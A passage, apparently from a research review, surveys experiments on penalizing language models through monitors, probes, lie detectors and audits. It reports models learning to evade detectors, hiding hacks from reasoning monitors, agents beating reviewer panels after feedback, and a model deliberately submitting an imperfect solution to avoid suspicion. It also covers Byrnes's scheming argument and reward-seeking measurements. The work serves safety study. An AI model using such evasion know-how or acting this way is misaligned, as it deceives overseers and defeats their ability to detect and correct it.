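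This cannot explain why the judge did no better than the 70 percent random monitor, which left a much larger incentive to hack. Unlike the random monitor's misses, the judge's followed a pattern. As training went on, the model's hacks changed in ways the judge failed to recognize. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges not used in training also lost 30 to 34 percent of their accuracy on these runs, so the new hacks were harder to recognize in general.

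The model learned to evade the probe in two stages. It first produced more of the hacks that the probe already missed. After hacking had become common, the model's activations also changed so that the probe gave hacks lower scores. The penalty alone caused this change, since the model received no direct information about how the probe worked.

More capable judges worked better during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. Models trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those trained against the standard judge solved 12.7 percent. A probe trained on hacks from the coding task itself also suppressed hacking, but in new runs the model's activations still shifted away from what this probe could detect.

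A monitor can remain accurate while a model trains against it. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, letting it revise its solutions over three turns. They penalized it using a monitor that had learned to recognize attempted shortcuts, successful or not. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. The monitor stayed accurate throughout, and the model continued to produce honest, correct solutions. But a monitor's accuracy before training is still a poor guide to p, because p depends on the hacks that the model later learns to produce.

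### Changing the size, frequency and form of the penalty

Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty in the coding task, setting it to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 3.0 reward for passing the tests, and changed how readily the monitor flagged a response. The last column of the table shows how much more reward a hack loses to the probe's penalty, on average, than another response does, based on detection rates before training.

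| Setting | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged | Penalty | Average extra loss for a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51 percent | 10 percent | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Half the penalty | 51 percent | 10 percent | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Twice the penalty | 51 percent | 10 percent | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Strict threshold | 13 percent | 1 percent | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Loose threshold | 88 percent | 40 percent | 3.0 | 1.4 |

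A hack gains 1.95 over an honest attempt, so by this estimate only the double penalty should deter hacking. With the light penalties and the strict thresholds, the model learned to hack without first learning to escape the monitor. Heavier penalties and looser thresholds both suppressed hacking more.

For each condition, Wong and colleagues compared the size of the penalties with the rest of the reward during the first 20 updates. Where the penalties were relatively larger, fewer runs ended in hacking or collapse (r = −0.65), but the model's activations also tended to shift further away from what the probe could detect, although this correlation was weaker (r = −0.24).

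In the most damaging condition, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and set at twice the reward for passing. The model stopped making real attempts at the problems in 40 percent of those runs. The probe penalized most real attempts, so a response that made no attempt and escaped the penalty had one of the best scores in its group, and the update made such responses more likely. The result resembles the behavior of a frightened rat that gives up almost all activity, but it came from comparing scores within a group. Only 12 of the paper's 670 training runs collapsed in this way.

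Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. With the probe, this prevented the shift in activations, but the model still learned to use the hacks that the probe missed. With the judge, it didn't help. Even when they used the true labels to drop every hack, four of ten runs ended in hacking. A dropped response has no effect on the policy's reward, so training never made hacking less likely. Some responses that tampered with the tests also solved the problem, and these kept their reward. An animal in extinction, by contrast, learns from each response that goes unrewarded.

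The incentive to hack also depends on how much reward the model gets from honest work. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the standard problems, where it initially succeeded 20 percent of the time. On an easier set, where it succeeded 49 percent of the time, it hacked in 60 percent of runs. Under the reward rules, these success rates make the gain from hacking 2.4 on the standard problems and about 1.5 on the easier ones. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 updates made little difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay hacking.

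Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They used easier training problems, a stronger judge, and monitors that flagged responses more readily. With the probe, they dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them. In the medical task, both monitors reduced the model's agreement with mistaken patients to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the biography task, the judge eliminated invented facts, but the probe, which caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged, barely reduced them.

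### Rare, heavy penalties against frequent, light ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the detection probability while holding the average penalty constant, which Wong and colleagues did not do. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer general requests. Its score came from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Reward models make mistakes that training can exploit.

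Wang and colleagues audited some responses at random. An audit replaced the original reward model's score with one from two stronger reward models. If the original score was too high by more than a set tolerance, the audit also subtracted a fine proportional to the excess. In each audited condition in the table, the probability of an audit times the rate of the fine was 1. The last column shows how often two judge models preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before this training.

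| Chance of an audit | Fine per unit of excess score | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 50 | 67.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 20 | 70.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 | 71.4 percent |

The frequent, mild audits improved the responses more. Each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit added about 4 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). The effect was in the same direction as in the planet game.

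The rare, heavy penalties reduced exploitation of the reward model but barely improved the responses. Without audits, about 41 percent of the model's gain in score had no matching gain in quality, and the 2 percent audits lowered this to 20 percent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that noise is part of the reason. They did not divide rewards by a standard deviation, so a heavy fine entered the update at full size. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2 percent audits and −7.5 with 20 percent audits, which means a few fined responses dominated some updates. GRPO's rescaling would also weaken a rare, heavy penalty, but by limiting how much each fine can count.

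More frequent audits also add more accurate scores to training, which could improve responses without deterring anything. Wang and colleagues checked this by auditing at a 5 percent rate without fines. The judges preferred the trained model in 68.0 percent of comparisons, so most of the improvement at that rate seems to come from the fines. Wang and colleagues did not run this check at 20 percent, where the additional accurate scores could matter more.

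Li and colleagues took a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses on the coding task and trained it for 40 more updates. When their checker examined a random third of the passing answers, with a penalty of 6.0, hacks made up 46 to 56 percent of responses by the end, compared with 53 percent without audits. At that audit rate, the expected penalty for a hack was at most 2.0, about the same as the gain from hacking in Wong and colleagues' example, so the incentives alone could explain why the audits failed.

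Li and colleagues had more success when they first checked the problems with the fewest passing answers. A missed hack gets a larger advantage when few other answers to the problem pass, so checks are more useful there. This method removed nearly all hacking in three runs and used about half as many checks as the random audits.

They also varied the number of checks and the size of the penalty with this method. Checking 20 percent of passing answers with a penalty of 6.0 suppressed hacking in both runs. Checking 10 percent with a penalty of 15.0 suppressed it only for a while. Hacking had returned to about 10 percent of responses by the end, and when training continued, it reached 45 percent within ten updates.

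The average penalty, calculated as the share checked multiplied by the penalty, was 1.2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the rarer, heavier penalty failed even though its average was larger. These averages are approximate because the checks were not random, and the heavier penalty was tested in only one run and its continuation. Still, the result is what one would expect from GRPO's limit on extreme penalties.

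The size of the penalty still mattered when the checker examined every passing answer. In three runs with a penalty of 3.0, hacks made up 21, 1 and 8 percent of responses in the last ten updates, but a penalty of 6.0 eliminated them. On a problem that the model cannot solve, a hack caught under the smaller penalty earns no less reward than an honest attempt, so the penalty creates no incentive to hack less.

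Li and colleagues used the starting model to calculate the total advantage that hacks would receive under each audit plan, including the effect of GRPO's rescaling where they used it. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether hacking would persist in 33 of 39 runs. In these two tasks, the average update predicted the outcome better than the average penalty did.

Occasional audits can also work if the correction is strong enough to make up for their rarity. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on a digit-replacement task. They audited all, half or a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the policy's gradient. Hacking declined at all three rates.

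### A lie detector that catches most lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a different misbehavior, deception. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant has information it might have reason to conceal. Each conversation comes with one truthful and one deceptive response. A lie detector reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, as the model processes a response.

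Simulated raters valued a truthful response at 1, a lie that the detector missed at 2 and a lie that it caught at −1. These values represent raters who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. If the detector misses lies at random and catches a share p of them, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

The average value of a lie equals the value of the truth when p is 1/3. The general rule gives the same answer, since the gain g from an undetected lie is 1 and the penalty C is 3. When p is 0.7, a lie is worth −0.1 on average, well below the value of the truth.

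Models trained with GRPO needed a much better detector than this. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of the lies in the training data, most of the models' responses were lies. Below that level, the rate of lying rose abruptly and soon exceeded 85 percent. With a detector that caught 95 percent of the lies, one model lied in 8 percent of its responses.

The calculation fails because it treats p as fixed, whereas a model can change p by changing how it lies. Suppose 70 percent of the lies in the data are of a kind the detector always catches, and the rest are of a kind it never catches. A model that tells both kinds in those proportions averages −0.1 per lie, while one that tells only the second kind earns 2 every time. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models behaved much like the second model, in that the detector used to train each one missed nearly all of its lies.

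Animals can also learn where punishment does not apply, as Marchant and colleagues' rats did when they resumed pressing in the chamber without shocks. An average over both chambers would not have predicted how much a rat pressed in either one. The rats could not choose their chamber, but a model under a monitor with blind spots is more like a rat that can choose where to press, so it can avoid most of the punishment without giving up the punished behavior.

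### Why some models stayed honest

In the GRPO experiments, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the raters' preferences, and the language model learned from that model's scores rather than directly from the detector. If the reward model could not distinguish caught lies from missed ones, it would have to give them similar scores, as though the detector missed lies at random. Evading the detector therefore earns the language model a higher reward only if the reward model learns which lies the detector misses.

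As the detector improves, the reward model has fewer missed lies to learn from. A detector that catches 95 percent of lies misses only one in 20. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that learned the exact values of the responses, which made it better at recognizing missed lies. This improvement made training less safe, because the language models became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75 percent of lies, compared with about 60 percent for the standard reward model in the same experiment.

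KL regularization, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, also limited lying. Its strength is written β. In principle, a policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty multiplies the starting odds between two responses by

e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference between their rewards. If an undetected lie scores 1 more than the truth, this factor is about 22,000 for the usual β of 0.1, and about 485 million for a β of 0.05. A smaller β can therefore make common a kind of lie that the starting model almost never told.

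The experiments fit this explanation. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, around 90 percent of responses were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and lying fell toward zero as β increased. β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty in that case to a reward model that had learned little about the few missed lies.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, produced much more honest models than GRPO. It trains on fixed pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and the model generates no responses during training. With realistic detectors, DPO models lied in fewer than 25 percent of their responses. Lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, without the sudden change seen with GRPO.

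The main difference is probably exploration. GRPO trains on the model's own responses, so if a new kind of lie escapes detection, the model can produce more of it and develop it further. A model trained with DPO can learn only from the lies already in the data. It can still learn that raters often preferred lies, which may explain the gradual increase, but it has little chance to learn which lies best escape detection.

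False alarms may be another problem. In a preliminary test, Cundy and Gleave penalized every flagged response, including truthful ones. Lying fell as detection improved, but rose again in some runs when the detector caught more than 90 percent of lies. At that rate it also flagged many truthful responses, and these false alarms may have given the reward model more information about what triggers the detector.

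### Fewer flags without less misbehavior

Suppression and evasion both reduce the number of responses that a monitor flags. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a known shortcut. Two of their monitors estimated how early the model had settled on its final answer, because the shortcut was available from the start. Zhou and Tao did three training runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

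By the end of training, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs, but 9 to 16 percent of responses were hacks in three runs and 88 to 94 percent were hacks in the other three. Someone who watched only the monitor could not have told these outcomes apart. Both outcomes occurred with each monitor, so chance events during training can decide whether the same penalty suppresses hacking or redirects it.

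Animal experiments seldom face this problem, because the equipment counts every press whether or not a shock follows. A developer needs a measure of misbehavior that does not depend on the monitor used in training. Zhou and Tao used additional tests that the model had not seen.

### Learning from being caught within a task

In all these training experiments, the penalty affected the model only through its weights. An agent can also change its behavior without a weight update, by reading that a reviewer has caught it and trying something else, as an animal can change its behavior after a single shock. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 15 language models and ten research tasks. The researchers told the models to cheat without being noticed by a panel of reviewing models, and gave them up to five attempts.

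The panel missed the cheating on the first attempt in 7 of the 150 combinations of model and task. After five attempts, the total had risen to 56. More attempts alone would have raised the total somewhat, so Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback in 79 combinations. Cheating escaped the panel in 20.3 percent of these when the agents learned only that their work had been rejected, and in 40.5 percent when they also received the panel's decision, its reasons and a record of earlier attempts.

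The models' weights never changed, so the agents must have adapted by using what they read. Because they were instructed to avoid detection, the experiment measures their ability to adapt this way, not how often they would do it unprompted. It does show that a penalty can give an agent information as well as deter it.

### Combinations that remain untested

The models in the training experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but larger models might find a monitor's blind spots sooner. The researchers also knew each loophole in advance and could label the misbehavior reliably. A developer who does not know what a model might exploit cannot measure p as easily.

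The monitors stayed on throughout training, so the experiments provide no evidence on how quickly misbehavior returns after penalties stop. They also provide little evidence that separates the effects of p and C. Wang and colleagues held the product of p and C constant, but their main result was about response quality, and their audits also supplied better scores. Li and colleagues changed both p and C in only a few runs.

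A more direct test could use the coding task with a simulated monitor that misses hacks at random and raises no false alarms. In one group of runs, the monitor could detect 90 percent of hacks on average and apply a penalty of 3.0 to each one it detects. In another, it could detect 30 percent and apply a penalty of 9.0. The average penalty per hack would be 2.7 in both groups, which exceeds the gain from hacking. Running both conditions with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would separate the effect of that division from the effect of limited sampling.

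## Arguments and developers' reports on what a detection-only penalty teaches

When a monitor penalizes only the hacks it detects, a model could learn not to hack, or it could learn not to hack in ways the monitor detects. Either way, it loses little reward during training, so its score doesn't indicate which lesson it learned. Its behavior would differ only where detection is unlikely.

The second lesson requires systematic misses, like those that the small models in the training experiments often learned to exploit.

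### The argument that visible behavior is not enough

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that the second lesson will win. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. Almost every reward function in reinforcement learning fits this description, including the reward models that score a chatbot's text. Scheming means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. The argument has five steps:

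1. An AI can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward.
2. No monitor catches every violation, especially in borderline cases.
3. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently, because some violations pay off. It consistently rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them."
4. Over time, the AI's motivation settles on the second rule.
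5. That motivation extends from trivial violations to serious ones. If the AI were sure that nobody would notice, it would want to copy itself to outside computers and gather money and power there.

Byrnes claims only that the AI would want to do this, not that it would get the chance. The argument is mainly about a future kind of AI that learns and plans much like the human brain. Byrnes extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

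One possible remedy is a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave that developers set up so they can penalize the AI for taking it. Byrnes expects the AI to get better at recognizing traps without losing interest in real opportunities, just as a prisoner punished for several escape attempts would still leave if a riot killed the guards and left the front door open. But the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him, so the analogy is weaker for a model that has no wish to misbehave when the penalties begin.

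Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception, so a model should learn it more easily. Byrnes answers that programs already learn exceptions when these help predict reward. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. It can learn this exception because the color is visible, whereas a monitor that misses violations at random gives no sign of when it will miss one.

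A commenter on the post raised a further objection, that training can encourage sneaky behavior only if the behavior succeeds before the trainer computes the reward. Episodes are still short compared with the time it would take to seize power, so the commenter thought Byrnes should say that training might encourage such behavior, not that it is bound to. Byrnes replied that people pursue plans lasting decades, far longer than the delay before any reward they have experienced. Another participant expected episodes to become much longer as developers train AI on longer tasks.

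A second objection was that monitors only have to be good enough to keep the AI from exploiting them systematically. Byrnes conceded that capable AI assistants might stop an AI from moving from small evasions to serious ones, but still thought that any violation they missed would reward the wrong motive.

Someone else asked whether the argument also applies to rewards that depend on an AI's internal activity, since the AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. There is some support for this worry, because training against Wong and colleagues' probe changed the model's activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

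### How good a monitor has to be

The two-action policy from the earlier calculations can be extended to test how far a monitor may fall short. Let m be the probability of misbehaving and v the share of misbehavior that is visible. The monitor catches all visible misbehavior and no hidden misbehavior. The average reward is then

J = R + m(g − vC)

If m and v each have a weight of their own, the expected gradients are

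dJ/dθₘ = m(1 − m)(g − vC)

dJ/dθᵥ = −m·v(1 − v)C

The first gradient makes misbehavior rarer while vC exceeds g, and more common once vC falls below g. The second always makes the remaining misbehavior less visible. The table assumes a gain of 1, a penalty of 5, a step size of 0.1 and a policy that initially misbehaves half the time.

| Visible share at the start | Lowest rate of misbehavior | Updates before misbehavior starts to rise |
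|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 39 percent | about 30 |
| 80 percent | 5 percent | about 280 |
| 90 percent | 0.06 percent | about 20,000 |

In the first row, a monitor that missed half of all misbehavior at random would impose an average penalty of 2.5, which would be enough to suppress the misbehavior. With a blind spot of the same size, the policy barely improves before it gets worse. In the last row, misbehavior falls to about 1 percent after 400 updates, the length of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, and a developer would probably consider the run a success.

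With enough training, hidden misbehavior comes to dominate in every row, as Byrnes's third step implies. But the policy can learn to hide misbehavior only while it still misbehaves, so a monitor with few blind spots can delay this outcome far beyond the length of a normal run. This supports the commenter's claim that monitors need not be perfect. Real models could do better than this calculation, because a penalty for visible hacks may also reduce hidden ones through shared weights, or worse, because a model may discover new ways to hide.

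### A goal or a set of habits

A model that ends up misbehaving only where the monitor cannot detect it may not have the goal of avoiding detection. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent during training but need not become the agent's goal. The computations that a policy-gradient update strengthens may not represent reward or a monitor at all.

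On this view, a model that evades a monitor may simply have kept the habits that nobody penalized. Byrnes disagrees, but does not assume that the AI wants reward for its own sake. An AI that wanted to write an excellent scientific paper could also benefit from a secret copy of itself with more computing power. The disagreement is therefore a narrow one about whether training gives the model an idea of detection that guides its choices in new situations.

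That difference leads to different predictions about a model's behavior after training:

| What the model learned | If it believes nobody is monitoring | If it learns that a new monitor checks for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Not to misbehave | Still behaves well | Still behaves well |
| To avoid detection | Misbehaves more openly | Changes how it misbehaves |
| Habits that the old monitor missed | Keeps the same habits | Keeps the same habits, even if the new monitor catches them |

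A model that hacks out of habit is still hacking, so it isn't necessarily safer than one that tracks detection. But a developer could find the habit with a different monitor and train it away, while a model that tracks detection might adapt to that monitor too.

### Penalties for what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of cheating. If developers also penalize those signs, they are penalizing a description of cheating rather than the act. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalizing flagged reasoning reduced the visible signs of cheating more than the cheating itself.

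*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

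If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model didn't mention about 11 of the original 100 and about 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model was also less explicit about many of the hacks it still mentioned.

The extended policy above can reproduce this pattern if "visible" means that the reasoning mentions the hack. When the penalty is smaller than the gain from hacking, hacking increases and mentions decrease from the first update. The published figures do not include the size of the penalty, so this is only a possible explanation.

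A developer's report on an accident is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because nobody chose the conditions in advance or repeated the run with different seeds. Google did have one useful comparison, a similar run in which the trainer no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the conclusion that the penalty made the model less open, but it does not establish that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, since hacking often increases during training without such a penalty.

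The figures also don't show what the model learned about monitors, because a habit of leaving out certain words would produce the same numbers as an intention to conceal the hacks. If it is only a habit, the model might leave those words out just as often when nobody was reading its reasoning. Researchers could settle this by comparing the model's reasoning on tasks that differ only in whether it believes that someone reads that reasoning.

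Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report. Google instead uses what the monitors find to repair flawed training environments. The model isn't penalized when a monitor catches it, so it gets no reward for escaping the monitor, and developers can still remove the opportunity to hack once they know about it.

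### Whether models learn to follow the grader

Changing what a model believes about its grader is a more direct way to tell habits from goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they count monitors as graders.

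They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. They then trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model could not copy the behavior of an AI in the text.

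Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

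Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Its behavior changed a lot when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a fixed habit of breaking promises would not have changed so much.

Setting the grader against another party was necessary because models had tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing when the documents described only one party's preference. A model might then follow the grader to please the user.

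A second set of tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described conflicts among these other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training, so later versions had not simply become better at using whatever the documents had taught them.

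Højmark and colleagues observed that sensitivity to the grader increased over this run. It is reasonable to infer that the reinforcement learning caused the increase, but there was no parallel run with a different reward to test this. Their second experiment has a better comparison, between the unmodified open model gpt-oss-120b and a version trained to hack. The version trained to hack shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

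The result may not hold for every model. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Neither study varied how often a monitor caught misbehavior, so they do not test step 3 of Byrnes's argument. They bear on step 4, because they measure whether a model's behavior comes to depend on what it believes about the grader. The behavior of one version of o3 clearly did on one kind of task. Højmark and colleagues warn that if this is common, penalties may only update a model's beliefs about what graders check. The effect of a penalty would then carry over less to situations without a grader, much as Byrnes expects of honeypots.

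Højmark and colleagues also review reports from other developers. During a test, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and that this distinction became stronger during training. Weakening the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. These cases show that some models represent graders and act on those representations, but nobody has traced the cases to penalties that followed only detected acts.

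### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to calculate which traits training makes more common, and tests it on several training setups and models. The method predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

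A simple count illustrates why, although it is not their derivation. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own loophole and its own monitor. A habit that helps on only one kind of task gets 100 useful updates. A general tendency to consider what the monitor will check could help on all ten, so it could get 1,000. If the run contains only one kind of task, both get 1,000.

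The same count applies to a general tendency to be honest, if honesty also earns reward on every kind of task. Adding more tasks therefore favors whatever tendency earns reward on all of them, which is honesty if the monitors are accurate and attention to the monitor if they all have recognizable blind spots. The prediction is only about the direction of this pressure, and a particular model may be unable to form a general idea of its grader.

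### Misbehavior that depends on the punisher's presence

Marchant and colleagues' rats resumed pressing the lever outside the chamber where they had been shocked. They could have done this without wanting to avoid being caught, and they had no way to hide a press. The experiments on places and signals can support the idea that behavior comes to depend on cues, but they cannot show whether a model has learned to conceal what it does.

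A model can even behave worse when a grader is visible. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks. Like the standard model, it still refused to help plan a terrorist attack or to escape onto the internet when dealing with ordinary users. But it would do these things if the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

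In this model, the sign of a grader increased misbehavior, probably because graders had rewarded cheating during training. Similarly, Holz and Azrin's pigeons pecked faster during shocks because shocks had come to signal food. In both cases, the cue's effect depended on the reward it predicted, so a monitor's presence should suppress hacking only if it reliably predicted less reward for hacking.

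The late version of o3 is less like a rat than like the "unaware" players in the planet game, who avoided the punished planet once the researchers had identified it. The o3 copies also changed their behavior after learning from text what the grader rewarded, before earning any reward under the new rule. A rat would have to experience the new rule first. A model that can learn about monitors by reading could start to evade one that has never penalized it, which could not be predicted from the schedule of past penalties.
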